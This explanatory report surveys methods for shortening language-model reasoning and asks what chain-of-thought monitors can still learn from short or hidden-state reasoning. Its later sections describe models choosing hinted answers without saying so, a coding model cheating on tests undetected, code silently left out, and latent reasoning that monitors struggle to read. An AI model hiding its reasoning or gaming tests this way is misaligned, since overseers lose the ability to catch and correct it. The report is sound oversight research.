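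The result depends heavily on the maximum. If the maximum is 1,000 tokens, shortening a trace from 3,000 tokens to 1,500 doesn't raise the score. *Correct, Concise and Complete* instead sets the maximum for each test to the original model's average length. It reports an average area of 71.6 and an average accuracy of 69.9% for Qwen3-8B, but the area can never exceed the accuracy, so the published scores can't come straight from the formula. The researchers probably rescaled them, which makes them useful for ranking methods on the same test but not as percentages.

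### When an average misleads

Suppose a test has 80 easy problems with traces of 2,000 tokens each and 20 hard ones with traces of 8,000. Training shortens the easy traces by 70% and the hard ones by 10%. The total falls from 320,000 tokens to 192,000, a saving of 40%, and 88% of that saving comes from the easy problems. The average saving per problem is 58%, but a customer who sends only hard problems saves 10%.

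Overall accuracy can also hide a larger drop on hard problems. If a fifth of the problems in a test set were hard, and accuracy on those fell from 50% to 40% while accuracy on the rest stayed the same, overall accuracy would fall by only two points.

In published results, the amount of shortening varies by task. The more aggressive version of the method in *Correct, Concise and Complete* shortened Qwen3-8B's responses by 50% on MATH-500, about 32% on AIME and GPQA-Diamond, 14% on long documents and 8% on programming. A test with long responses can also dominate an average of token counts. When Li and colleagues applied SWAP to a 7-billion-parameter model, responses on the programming test LiveCodeBench shrank from 31,055 tokens to 16,929, which accounted for 40% of the tokens saved across all six tests.

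### A minimum number of tokens

In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) asked whether the style of compression matters or only the resulting length. They tested five conventional models with 31 prompts on three sets of 500 mathematics questions. Some prompts limited the number of words, letters, tokens or steps. Others asked for a style, such as equations only, no spaces, or Chinese. The table shows some results on the mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test.

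| Prompt | GPT-4o tokens | GPT-4o accuracy (%) | Llama 3.3 70B tokens | Llama 3.3 70B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 586 | 81 | 552 | 74 |
| Be concise | 415 | 80 | 443 | 77 |
| Respond in Chinese | 326 | 75 | 363 | 74 |
| Only numbers or equations | 222 | 79 | 304 | 63 |
| No proper grammar | 189 | 79 | 217 | 68 |
| Only bullet points | 185 | 75 | 194 | 70 |
| Only the final answer | 10 | 42 | 20 | 43 |

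When Lee and colleagues plotted accuracy against response length, most prompts fell close to a single curve, especially for the stronger models. They also found that on one MATH-500 question, 29 of the 31 prompts fit a simple threshold: Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right when it wrote more than about 53 tokens and wrong when it wrote fewer.

A question's token complexity for a given model is a hypothesized minimum response length. The model is expected to answer correctly if its response is at least that long and incorrectly if it is shorter, provided that the text is reasonably informative. The estimate is the length that best separates right from wrong answers among the model's 31 attempts at the question. Across models and tests, the estimated lengths classified 90% to 97% of attempts correctly and predicted each prompt's overall accuracy with an average error of about 6% or less.

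These figures somewhat overstate the support for the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues fitted each threshold to the same attempts they used to test it, and a question that a model always or never gets right fits a threshold automatically. The Llama results also depart from the single curve. When limited to equations, Llama wrote more than it did with bullet points but scored seven points lower, so style matters for some models.

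If the hypothesis holds, the ideal strategy is to write only the minimum number of tokens each question needs. GPT-4o would then average 172 tokens on MATH-500 instead of 635, and 24 on GSM8K's primary-school problems instead of 266. The prompt "Be concise" reduced these averages only to 505 and 190. No prompt is likely to reach the ideal, because the model would have to know each question's minimum in advance. TALE, which has the model estimate a budget first, did slightly worse on the trade-off between length and accuracy than telling GPT-4o not to use proper grammar. Lee and colleagues came close to the ideal only with a perfect checker, which let them ask for a bare answer first and request reasoning only when that answer was wrong.

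Later training results weaken the idea that length alone sets accuracy. Li and colleagues compared SWAP with ThinkPrune on the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model, and SWAP's responses were both shorter and more accurate on all six tests. On MATH-500, SWAP scored 86.5% with 1,597 tokens, while ThinkPrune scored 83.1% with 2,332. These results are still compatible with the hypothesis, because token complexity depends on both the question and the model, and training produces a new model. A threshold measured with prompts is therefore a poor guide to what training can achieve.

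Only theory can establish a minimum reasoning length that no training can remove. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) proves one for a simplified transformer that can move only a fixed amount of information between parts of its input at each step. The number of reasoning tokens this model needs grows at least in proportion to the length of the input on three tasks: deciding whether most symbols in a list are ones, finding three numbers that sum to zero in modular arithmetic, and determining whether two points in a network are connected. Taking a majority isn't an inherently serial task, so the minimum comes from the limit on moving information and not from a shortage of layers. The proofs give only a rate of growth, and they may not apply to a model that can move more information.

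### Redundant text and working steps

In the table, dropping grammar removed 397 of GPT-4o's 586 tokens and lowered accuracy by only two points, so most of those tokens were probably just phrasing. Dropping the next 179, which left only the final answer, lowered accuracy by another 37 points because those tokens contained the working.

Another kind of redundancy is that reasoning models often summarise their solution after they finish reasoning. *Correct, Concise and Complete* fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on traces without these summaries, and its responses shrank from 8,295 tokens to 7,475, while accuracy went from 69.9% to 70.1%.

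Redundancy inside the reasoning itself is harder to find. Li and colleagues scored chunks of reasoning for SWAP and found that longer traces contained a smaller share of useful chunks, which supports the view that much of the extra length is repetition. But a low score doesn't prove that a chunk is useless. In a long calculation, an early subtotal may barely change the probability of the final answer, even though the model can't finish without it. Deleting every low-scoring chunk would therefore remove some of the needed computation along with the repetition.

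### Harder problems, larger models and unfamiliar tasks

On easy tests, a model can lose nearly all its reasoning with little drop in score. *Correct, Concise and Complete* evaluated Qwen3-8B on a scale that rewards both accuracy and brevity. On MATH-500, the model scored 81.7 with its reasoning phase and 81.3 without it. On AIME 2025, removing that phase lowered the score from 75.8 to 16.0.

A budget can also preserve accuracy on one hard test but reduce it on another. Li and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter version of L1-Exact, which wrote about 4,000 tokens on AIME and 3,700 on GPQA. It scored almost nine points lower than the original model on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, but its GPQA score stayed at 48%. SWAP scored higher than the original model on both AIME exams with 4,700 to 5,400 tokens, so matching the original's accuracy there doesn't require the roughly 10,000 tokens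 it used.

*OptimalThinkingBench* has a set of easy questions and a harder set of puzzles and competition problems. On the harder set, Qwen3-8B scored 14.0% with thinking off and 47.7% with it on, while its output grew from 2,223 tokens to 13,858. Aggarwal and colleagues chose the puzzles because a small thinking model beat a much larger non-thinking one on them, so the gap shows that some tasks benefit from thinking but not how common those tasks are. The amount of text needed also varied between models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 57.9% with 4,968 tokens, while Qwen3-235B scored 55.5% with 12,057.

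The evidence on model size is mixed. HMPO shortened reasoning least on its largest model, while the method in *Correct, Concise and Complete* shortened it most on its largest. However, Alibaba had trained Qwen3-32B directly with reinforcement learning and the smaller Qwen3 models on a bigger model's traces, so size may not explain the larger reduction. Lee and colleagues found a clearer effect on GSM8K, where Claude 3.5 Haiku and the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about equally accurate, but Haiku's average token complexity was 42 and Sonnet's was 18. Their averages count a question that a model never solves as zero tokens, so on harder tests a weaker model can appear to need fewer tokens than it does.

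Training a model to shorten its reasoning on mathematics can lower its accuracy in other subjects. *Correct, Concise and Complete* reports training Qwen3-8B on mathematics with several older length methods. A hard cutoff that fell from 8,000 tokens to 4,000 raised the model's score on MATH-500 from 81.7 to 89.1 but lowered its score on GPQA-Diamond from 69.4 to 61.0. A softer penalty above 8,000 tokens lowered the GPQA-Diamond score to 62.9. None of the methods improved the score on programming. The trained models may need most of the text they write for code, or they may not have learned which parts to leave out, and these results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

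### Coding agents and office work

Agents can also use fewer tokens by doing less of the task, as they do at low effort settings, but this can greatly reduce quality. On GDPval-AA, a test of realistic office tasks, Claude Opus 5 used about eight times as many tokens at max effort as at low, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it scored 407 Elo points higher. A gap that size in Elo, a rating system from chess, means the max-effort output should win about 91% of comparisons.

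According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens per coding task as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its results were mixed. Its Coding Agent Index score rose from 55 to 62, mostly because its score on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 37% to 56%. Its score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, fell from 72% to 68%. That loss may depend on the setup, since OpenAI reports a small rise on the same test, from 72.7% to 74.1%, using each model's best effort level. On GDPval-AA, Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with Sol's 45, and its rating dropped by about 45 points, plausibly because it did less work.

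Developers' own tasks give some evidence that reasoning can be shortened too far. micjm's blog post *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026) uses data from Agent Duel, a service where coding agents compete on real work. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol reasoned about as much as their opponents on the same tasks. Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, reasoned much less (p = 0.0064 and p = 0.00013), and the post calls them "underthinking outliers". It links this to the models' poor reception, but it doesn't show that more reasoning would have produced better code. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the models' benchmark scores went up. Both findings could be right if the benchmarks don't measure some of what developers want from an agent.

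### Token use across frontier models

Newer commercial models often need fewer tokens for the same score, but not always. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* describes an early example, in which Claude Opus 4.5 at high effort beat Sonnet 4.5 by 4.3 points with 48% fewer tokens. The next table gives comparisons from 2026, mostly at maximum effort.

| Models compared | Test | Output tokens | Score |
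|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 → Fable 5.1 | Intelligence Index, 1 September | 1.7 times as many | 62 → 66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | Coding Agent Index | A third as many | 55 → 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | Intelligence Index, 9 September | 78,000 and 27,000 per task | 53 and 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra → GPT-6.2 Astra | Intelligence Index, November | Fewer | Up 5 points |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index twice over this period. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the version in use at the start of September, 53 on the next and 57 on the one after. In the most striking row, Astra and Fable 5.1 tie only on the newer selection of tests. On the earliest version, OpenAI lists Astra at 61.2 and Fable 5.1 at 65.7. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so comparisons of token counts between developers are slightly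 inexact.

A model can use fewer tokens because it was trained to leave out unnecessary text, or because it makes more progress with each token. Academic experiments isolate the first cause by comparing the same model before and after training. Successive commercial models may differ in almost every respect, so comparing them may not separate the two causes.

Scores with reasoning switched off partly separate the causes. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 45 without reasoning, using 12 million output tokens over the whole index, and at 53 at max effort, using 60 million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 47 at max effort, apparently on the same version of the index, only two points more than Astra scored without reasoning. Shorter reasoning can't explain that small gap, so much of Astra's saving probably comes from greater ability per token, although the model may still have worked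 through some steps in its visible answers. OpenAI credits Astra with an "ability to solve problems with fewer written steps". If Astra uses recurrent depth, as reported, some of those steps may have moved into computation that token counts don't include.

The evidence for GPT-6.2 is less complete. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. A Chinese technology press article, 雷峰网's *深拆 GPT-6.2 Astra*, puts the reduction for Astra at 22%.

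OpenAI's cost figures give a rough minimum for how much token use fell between two of its models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Prices per token fell by 20% for output and new input and by 60% for cached input, which is text the system has already processed. Even if the whole bill had been for cached input, the lower price would have reduced the cost only to 40% of the original. Token use must therefore have fallen by at least a sixth, though some of that reduction could be in input tokens.

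The same check is inconclusive for GPT-6.2 Sol, which matched GPT-6 Astra's score on the November index at about 15% of the cost per task. Sol's prices are between a tenth and a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's, so the lower prices alone could explain the saving, even if Sol wrote just as much. Without scores for the GPT-6.2 models with reasoning switched off, there is also no similar way to tell how much of their reduction in tokens came from training for brevity.

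## What a monitor can still learn from shortened reasoning

A shortened trace can lead to the right answer and still leave out what an overseer needs to know. Suppose a user adds "my professor thinks it's B" to a multiple-choice question, and the model chooses B because of that remark. The model could disclose this in one sentence, but it can answer B without that sentence, so a reward for short, correct answers does not encourage the disclosure. Shortened text reasoning has a safety advantage over hidden-state reasoning only if it retains such disclosures.

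### How researchers measure monitorability

Monitorability is how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it followed a hint or cheated on a test. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the company's summary of its paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, treats it as a property of the model and its monitor together. The monitor is usually another language model that reads the reasoning trace, and a more capable monitor can infer more from the same text.

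OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three kinds. In intervention tests, researchers change the input, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell from the trace whether the change affected the answer. In process tests, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took on a problem with only a few possible solutions. In outcome-property tests, the monitor has to predict something about the output that researchers can check independently, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

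The score is called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

A monitor that flags 80% of the cases with the behaviour and clears 90% of those without it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Flagging everything or nothing scores 0, and tossing a coin scores 0.25. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because misbehaviour is usually rare. If 5% of traces involve cheating, a monitor that never flags anything is 95% accurate.

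Intervention tests need to correct for answers the model would have given without the intervention. Suppose a model chooses B in 20% of attempts without a hint and in 60% with one. About a third of the B answers given with the hint would have occurred anyway, so even a perfect monitor should flag only two-thirds of them. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the true positive rate in g-mean² allows for this. OpenAI has since released most of its test datasets and the scoring code. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) also added a filter for questions on which random variation swamps the effect of the intervention.

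### Longer reasoning and the monitorability tax

OpenAI found that models are usually easier to monitor when they reason for longer. In almost every setting, reading the chain-of-thought also worked much better than reading only the model's actions and final outputs. Two large reinforcement learning runs did little harm to monitorability, although OpenAI warns that limits on reasoning length could encourage models to reason less.

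These results don't establish that shortening a trace makes it less informative. A model at a higher effort level does more work as well as writing more text, so its trace contains more for a monitor to find. A trace that leaves out only a fourth check of the same sum might be just as useful to the monitor.

OpenAI also compared large and small models from a family whose pretraining computation varied about a hundredfold. It gave them all reinforcement learning on the same tasks and tested each at several effort levels. When a smaller model at high effort was about as capable as a larger one at low effort, the smaller model was easier to monitor. This is probably because a larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

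The smaller model needs more computation in total and may be slightly less capable. OpenAI calls this the monitorability tax. For example, suppose a large model costs $10 per million tokens and solves a problem in 2,000 tokens, while a smaller one costs $3 per million and needs 10,000. The large model's trace costs 2 cents and the small one's costs 3 cents, so the tax is 1 cent. If a developer could halve the small model's trace without making it less informative, it would cost 1.5 cents and the tax would disappear. The user might still wait longer for the smaller model, and OpenAI did not account for that delay.

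OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well. It also measured capability only on mathematics, science and programming, so switching to a smaller model could reduce capability more on less familiar work.

Follow-up questions may take less compute than other ways of learning more from a short trace. After a model had answered, OpenAI asked it something like "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor both the old and the new reasoning. This helped most at low reasoning effort, and it helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the question, not the reasoning behind it. A developer could ask such questions only in cases that need a closer look, so that only those cases use extra tokens. The results are preliminary, and OpenAI tried only a few questions.

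### What length penalties remove

The most direct evidence that shortening harms oversight comes from an experiment by Little, published in July 2026 and revised in August. According to the news site NeuronFeed, Little trained versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B to reason at different target lengths, then gave them questions with misleading hints. The shortened traces mentioned the hints 7 to 35 percentage points less often than the longer ones, but the hints changed the models' answers almost as often. The monitor's detection rate fell from 69% to 49% on Qwen3-14B and from 60% to 48% on Qwen3-4B. The models kept most of their accuracy, so a developer looking only at test scores would not have noticed the drop in detection.

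Shorter traces have less room to mention hints, so the experiment controlled for length by randomly deleting sentences from the full traces until they were as short as the compressed ones. The compressed traces still mentioned the hints far less often than the randomly shortened ones. If a 40-sentence trace is randomly cut to 10 sentences, a single mention of the hint survives a quarter of the time, but if the trace mentions the hint four times, at least one mention survives about 70% of the time. A model trained to be brief could exceed these rates by keeping one mention. These models did worse than random deletion, so training must have removed mentions of the hint more readily than other text.

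The experiment doesn't show why this happened. The simplest explanation is that a length penalty favours dropping whatever doesn't help the model reach the rewarded answer, and mentioning a hint's influence rarely helps. This could happen even if the models had no tendency to conceal things.

Luc Feron and a co-author report the opposite effect in *Side effects of length penalty in RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on mathematics with Arora and Zanette's reward, then tested them on 5,000 general knowledge questions with hints. As the traces got shorter, the models' reasoning more often gave the hint as a reason when they switched to the hinted option. When asked in separate follow-up questions, the models trained to reason more briefly were also more likely to admit using a hint that their reasoning had mentioned.

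Arora and Zanette had found that a length penalty made models less faithful, meaning that their reasoning was a less accurate account of what caused their answers. Their result differs from that of Feron's team mostly because the two teams counted different things. Arora and Zanette searched for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", so a trace counted as faithful even if it mentioned the professor and then claimed to decide independently. Feron's team used a language model as a judge, which did not count such a trace as faithful. When Feron's team applied both definitions to Arora and Zanette's models, mentions fell and open reliance rose. Little's experiment also counted mentions, which may explain part of the disagreement. It doesn't explain why Little's monitor detected the hints less often, since open reliance on a hint should be easy to detect.

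Shorter traces were more faithful even before the penalty, so the penalty might have raised the faithfulness rate only by making short traces more common. The researchers estimated that this effect leaves about 59% of the increase unexplained. The hint's position in the prompt also changed the results considerably, so small differences in setup could easily produce conflicting findings.

The programming test revealed a failure that none of the hint tests would catch. Qwen3-4B had to move one method out of a class and return the whole revised program. After training with a length penalty, it often made the change correctly but stopped before copying the unchanged methods that came later. When a later method also needed editing, it included that method. A language model that read the traces could not detect that Qwen3-4B would leave code out. A monitor that compared the finished program with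 the request could have caught the omission, so shortened reasoning probably makes it more important to check the output as well.

### When shortening does little harm

Lewis-Lim and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of shortening methods. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, using ThinkPrune's hard limit, L1's target lengths and the Kimi Team's length reward. They then tested monitorability on requests for advice where information about the user's views could sway the model, and on medical questions that included a misleading remark, such as that most colleagues favoured a particular answer.

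The trained models mostly remained monitorable, acknowledging these influences about as often as the originals did except under very heavy compression. Where monitorability fell, the loss depended on how much shorter the traces were than the original model's, and absolute length predicted it poorly. One model could write longer traces than another and still be much harder to monitor, so a fixed minimum for every model, such as 500 tokens, would be a poor safeguard. Little's largest reported losses in faithfulness also came from the shortest traces, which suggests the two studies may agree more than their headline findings imply.

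*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) offers weaker evidence in the same direction. DiffusionGemma, a variant of Google's Gemma that drafts blocks of text instead of single tokens, reasoned more briefly than Gemma on every monitorability test and was about as easy to monitor. However, the researchers suspect that DiffusionGemma sometimes reasons in ways its text doesn't reveal. The two models also generate text differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

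Lewis-Lim and colleagues found larger losses in faithfulness, which they measured by asking whether a trace helps someone predict what the model will do on a similar case. Other language models made these predictions with and without the trace, and the score was

(accuracy with the trace − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

If the trace raises the accuracy of the predictions from 70% to 80%, the score is 0.1 / 0.3, or 33%. After training, the score was significantly lower in 11 of 15 combinations of model and method. L1 shortened Olmo3's traces by about 70% and cut its score from 38.4% to about 21%, but the Kimi reward shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%.

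The main cause was that the models had become less consistent. On one set of diabetes questions, the original Olmo3 model answered yes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, citing glucose in its traces as the deciding factor. After L1 training with a medium budget, it answered yes in about half of its attempts for prediabetic patients and a quarter of those for patients with normal glucose. It still described prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor in its traces, but a reader could no longer predict the answer from it. The faithfulness score on these questions dropped from 76.7% to 11.8%. Reading the traces more carefully wouldn't solve the problem for a monitor, because the same model may answer the same question differently the next time.

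### Training a short trace to be more informative

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to restore what compression had removed. Their method rewards a trace for being informative about the output that follows it. The program calculates how probable the model finds each output after its own trace and after the traces from its other attempts at the same prompt. The reward is

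log(probability after its own trace / average probability after all the traces) / output length.

Suppose the output is a single token whose probability is 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after three others. The average of the four is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8 / 0.3), or 0.98. If the output is equally probable after every trace, the reward is zero, because a reader learns nothing about the output from the trace that the prompt didn't already reveal. On average, this reward estimates the mutual information between trace and output, a standard measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

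The training program also caps rewards within each group of attempts at the 75th percentile, so the model gains nothing by improving its most informative traces and has to work on the worst ones. A separate term penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace, which discourages it from raising its score by changing what its words mean. The method uses no monitor during training and no labels for good or bad behaviour.

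The researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B for 200 steps to shorten its reasoning, with a length penalty that applied only when every attempt at a question was correct. A language model then rated the traces from 0 to 4 on whether they contained all the reasoning needed for the output and whether a person could follow them. The score in the table combines the two ratings. The restored scores are calculated from the reported share of the loss that was recovered.

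| Test | Original score | Compressed | Restored | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 | 3.48 | 3.66 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.87 | 3.91 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.63 | 3.68 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

If compression shortened a trace from 8,000 tokens to 3,000, keeping 80% of the saving would mean a restored length of 4,000. At $10 per million tokens, the restored trace would cost 4 cents, compared with 3 cents for the compressed trace and 8 cents for the original. Accuracy held steady or improved on MMLU-Pro and AIME, and two other language models used as judges also rated the GPQA-Diamond traces as improved.

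However, a plain reward for longer traces was competitive with the new objective on the compressed model, so much of the recovery may come from restoring some of the traces' length. Stronger evidence for the objective comes from a coding model whose traces no longer showed when it cheated on tests. The objective raised the share of cheating that a monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, while a length reward that produced traces of about the same length raised it to only 3.9%.

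Anwar and colleagues also looked for stretches of reasoning that changed the probability of the model's final answer by more than ten percentage points. The length penalty cut the average GPQA-Diamond trace from 70.8 sentences to 24.1, but the share of influential stretches went from 29.0% to 26.4%, a difference within the margin of error. The penalty therefore seems to have removed influential and uninfluential text at similar rates. If it had removed only filler, the share of influential stretches should have risen.

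A trace can be informative about the output without revealing what an overseer wants to know. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) criticises mutual information because it can reward details unrelated to the behaviour being monitored. For example, a trace that lays out every step of an argument for B makes the answer B easy to predict, even if the model chose B because of the professor. The ratings in the table might not reveal this, since they measure whether the reasoning supports the output. They therefore don't show that the same training would restore the hint detection lost in Little's experiment.

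### Monitoring reasoning in hidden states

Latent reasoning leaves no text to read, but a monitor with access to the model's internal numbers can still look for signs of a hint. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared this with reading text, using versions of the small model Llama-3.2-1B. One version wrote its reasoning, and two others, CODI and SIM-CoT, fed hidden states back in as input instead of writing tokens. On mathematics, the written reasoning consisted only of equations such as 3*400=1200, so it was already nearly as short as text can get.

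The researchers added a sentence suggesting the correct answer and counted a model as relying on the hint if its answer changed to match. Because not all the models did this naturally, they trained each one to use hints at a range of rates. The table gives the monitors' average scores on familiar test questions, followed by scores on a different dataset. The score is the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen case of reliance above a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal numbers at the answer. The logit lens turns a hidden state into words by applying the model's output layer to it.

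| Model | What the monitor reads | Mathematics | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Text | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| | Probe | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| CODI | Logit lens text | 0.89 → 0.83 | 0.77 → 0.63 |
| | Probe | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Logit lens text | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.57 |
| | Probe | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.78 → 0.53 |

The type of task mattered more than whether the reasoning was written or latent. On mathematics, when a model followed the hint, its final answer disagreed with its last calculation 79% of the time, compared with only 4% otherwise. Even bare equations were enough to reveal this mismatch. On common-sense questions, the model could write a plausible argument for the hinted answer, so mismatches were much less common. When the researchers created mismatches by swapping in reasoning from unrelated questions, the text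 monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

Written reasoning was easier to monitor on unfamiliar common-sense questions, where the probe on SIM-CoT did little better than guessing. The mathematics scores may also make latent reasoning look easier to monitor than it is. For a model with no intermediate reasoning, a monitor that read only the text of the answer scored 0.87. The monitor had probably learned which questions the model couldn't have solved without help, a strategy that would work for any kind of reasoning.

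Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tried to recover the reasoning from the latent steps. They trained small versions of CODI and a similar design, Coconut, with six latent steps per problem. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer when all six steps were removed, so they had no reason to look for the solution in those steps.

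On primary-school mathematics, the models did use the latent steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted each hidden state into its ten most likely words and searched these for the numbers in a known solution. In one problem, someone solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The hidden states contained 30, then 40, then the total of 70. The search found a complete solution in 65–93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model, and in 24–36% of wrong ones. It found solutions taken from unrelated problems only 2–8% of the time. For three of the four models, the search had to take most of the starting numbers from the question, because the hidden states held mainly intermediate results.

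An overseer usually doesn't have a known solution to search for. The researchers therefore built a second method, which proposes a calculation for each hidden state and then changes a number in the question to see whether the state changes as expected. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, this method found a verified solution for 67% of correct answers when all three checks on every step had to succeed, and for 93% when one was enough. It found one much less often for wrong answers. A failed search is a useful warning that an answer may be wrong, but it leaves the overseer without an explanation of the answers that most need one.

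The method was also less reliable on a larger model. For Coconut, the share of verified solutions was up to 49 percentage points lower on Llama, with about a billion parameters, than on GPT-2, with 124 million. All the latent models in both studies had learned from written solutions, which probably made their hidden states easier to translate into words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining may be harder to interpret. Neither study tested recurrent depth, the technique reportedly used in GPT-6 Astra. Astra's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports lower monitorability than in earlier models.

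## Shortened text and hidden-state reasoning compared on cost

Latent reasoning replaces text that people can read, so a developer needs some benefit in return, which could be a lower bill. The saving depends on what the model computes in place of written tokens and on how long the text would have been.

### Computation in place of written tokens

When a model writes text, it converts its final hidden state into a token, which becomes the next input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that skips this conversion during reasoning. After the question, a marker switches the model into latent mode, where each final hidden state becomes the next input directly. After a fixed number of steps, a second marker switches the model back to text, and it writes its answer.

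Each latent step still needs a full forward pass and still adds an entry to the KV cache, so Coconut saves money and time only by taking fewer steps. GPT-2 scored 34.1% on GSM8K with Coconut, using 8.2 tokens, including six latent steps. It scored 42.9% with 25.0 tokens when it wrote out its reasoning, and 16.5% when it answered immediately.

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, kept the idea but changed the training. They train one model as both teacher and student. The teacher learns to write out the solution before the answer, while the student takes six latent steps and then answers. Training pushes the student's hidden states at the colon in "The answer is:", just before the answer, towards the teacher's, so that the latent steps learn to affect the answer in the same way as the written ones. GPT-2 scored 43.7% on GSM8K with CODI, compared with 44.1% with written reasoning.

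A model with recurrent depth still writes tokens but does more computation for each one. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model with two opening layers, four middle layers that run repeatedly and two closing layers. Each loop takes in the state from the previous loop and the output of the opening layers, so the model keeps access to the original input. With 32 loops, the model runs 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer computations using only eight distinct layers. GPT-6 Astra reportedly loops its layers too, although Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, called such accounts "architecture rumors".

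A looped model needs fewer parameters than a conventional model of the same depth, but it does no less arithmetic per token. Geiping's model has 3.5 billion parameters, 1.5 billion of them in the looped layers. At 32 loops, it does about as much arithmetic per token as a conventional model with 1.5 × 32 + 2 = 50 billion parameters. At two bytes each, its weights take up 7 gigabytes instead of 100, which leaves more memory for users' caches.

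Simple looping also makes the user wait longer, because the second loop can't start until the first has finished. *LoopCoder-v2* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a parallel version in which a token's second loop starts from the previous token's first-loop state instead of its own. The hardware still does twice the arithmetic, but it can run both loops at once, so the wait is close to that of a single pass.

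| Method | What it replaces | What it saves | What it doesn't save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, CODI | Many written tokens with a few latent steps | Tokens and waiting time | Computation per step |
| Recurrent depth | Extra layers with repeated ones | Parameters | Arithmetic per token |

### Two break-even calculations

Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens on a problem, and a latent method reaches the same accuracy in 1,000 steps. Switching saves 9,000 steps. If training for brevity first cuts the text to 5,000 tokens, switching saves only 4,000. At $10 per million tokens or steps, the possible saving per problem falls from 9 cents to 4 cents, though the latent method still takes only one-fifth as many steps as the shortened text has tokens.

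The amount saved per problem matters because redesigning a model has a fixed cost. If the redesign cost $10 million, the developer would recover it after about 111 million problems at 9 cents each, or 250 million at 4 cents. A small company might never handle that many problems, but a large provider would probably pass either number quickly.

This calculation assumes that a latent step takes as much compute as a written token. It leaves out the prompt, the answer, and the fact that cache reading grows with the square of the length. If we count only cache reading, cutting the text to 5,000 tokens achieves about 76% of the latent method's saving. On long traces, shortened text therefore captures more of the benefit than we would estimate from token counts alone.

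If a 60-layer model with recurrent depth runs 20 of its layers twice, each token passes through the equivalent of 80 layers and takes 80/60 = 1.33 times as much compute. The loop reduces total compute only if the trace shrinks to less than 60/80, or 75%, of its former length. An 8,000-token trace must fall below 6,000 tokens, and if a length penalty has already cut it to 4,000, the looped model must get below 3,000.

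This comparison assumes that every layer takes the same compute and that total compute depends only on the number of layers a token passes through. Prompt tokens also go through the extra layers, so a long prompt makes it harder for hidden-state reasoning to be more efficient than shortened text. A separate cache for each loop would make it harder still, while a shorter trace would make it easier by reducing cache reads.

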